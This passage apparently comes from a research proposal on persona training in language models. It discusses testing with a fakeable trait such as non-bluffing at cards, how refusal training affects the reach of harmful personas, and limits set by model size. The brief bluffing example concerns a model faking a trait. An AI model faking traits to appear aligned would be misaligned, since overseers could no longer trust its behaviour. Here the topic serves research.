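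A harmless trait that a model can sometimes fake would test that argument better. For example, the researchers could train a model to play a simple card game without bluffing. A bluffer with good cards looks exactly like an honest player, so some of the rewarded answers would fit both characters.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and collect preference data on attempts to provoke bad answers, but they do nothing comparable for casual language. This training could make harmful personas harder to reach than the formality results suggest, or leave gaps in contexts that the data didn't cover. Liu and colleagues found that RLHF improved steerability less for controversial social positions, such as opposition to same-sex marriage, than for other political positions, which hints that its effect depends on how sensitive the material is.

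Model size also limits the conclusions. The five-arm study is affordable at around 7 billion parameters, which is roughly the size at which De Marez and colleagues found that tuning begins to increase resistance to social pressure more consistently. The researchers would have to repeat at least the formal arm and its unrelated personas at 32 billion parameters before applying the result to larger models.
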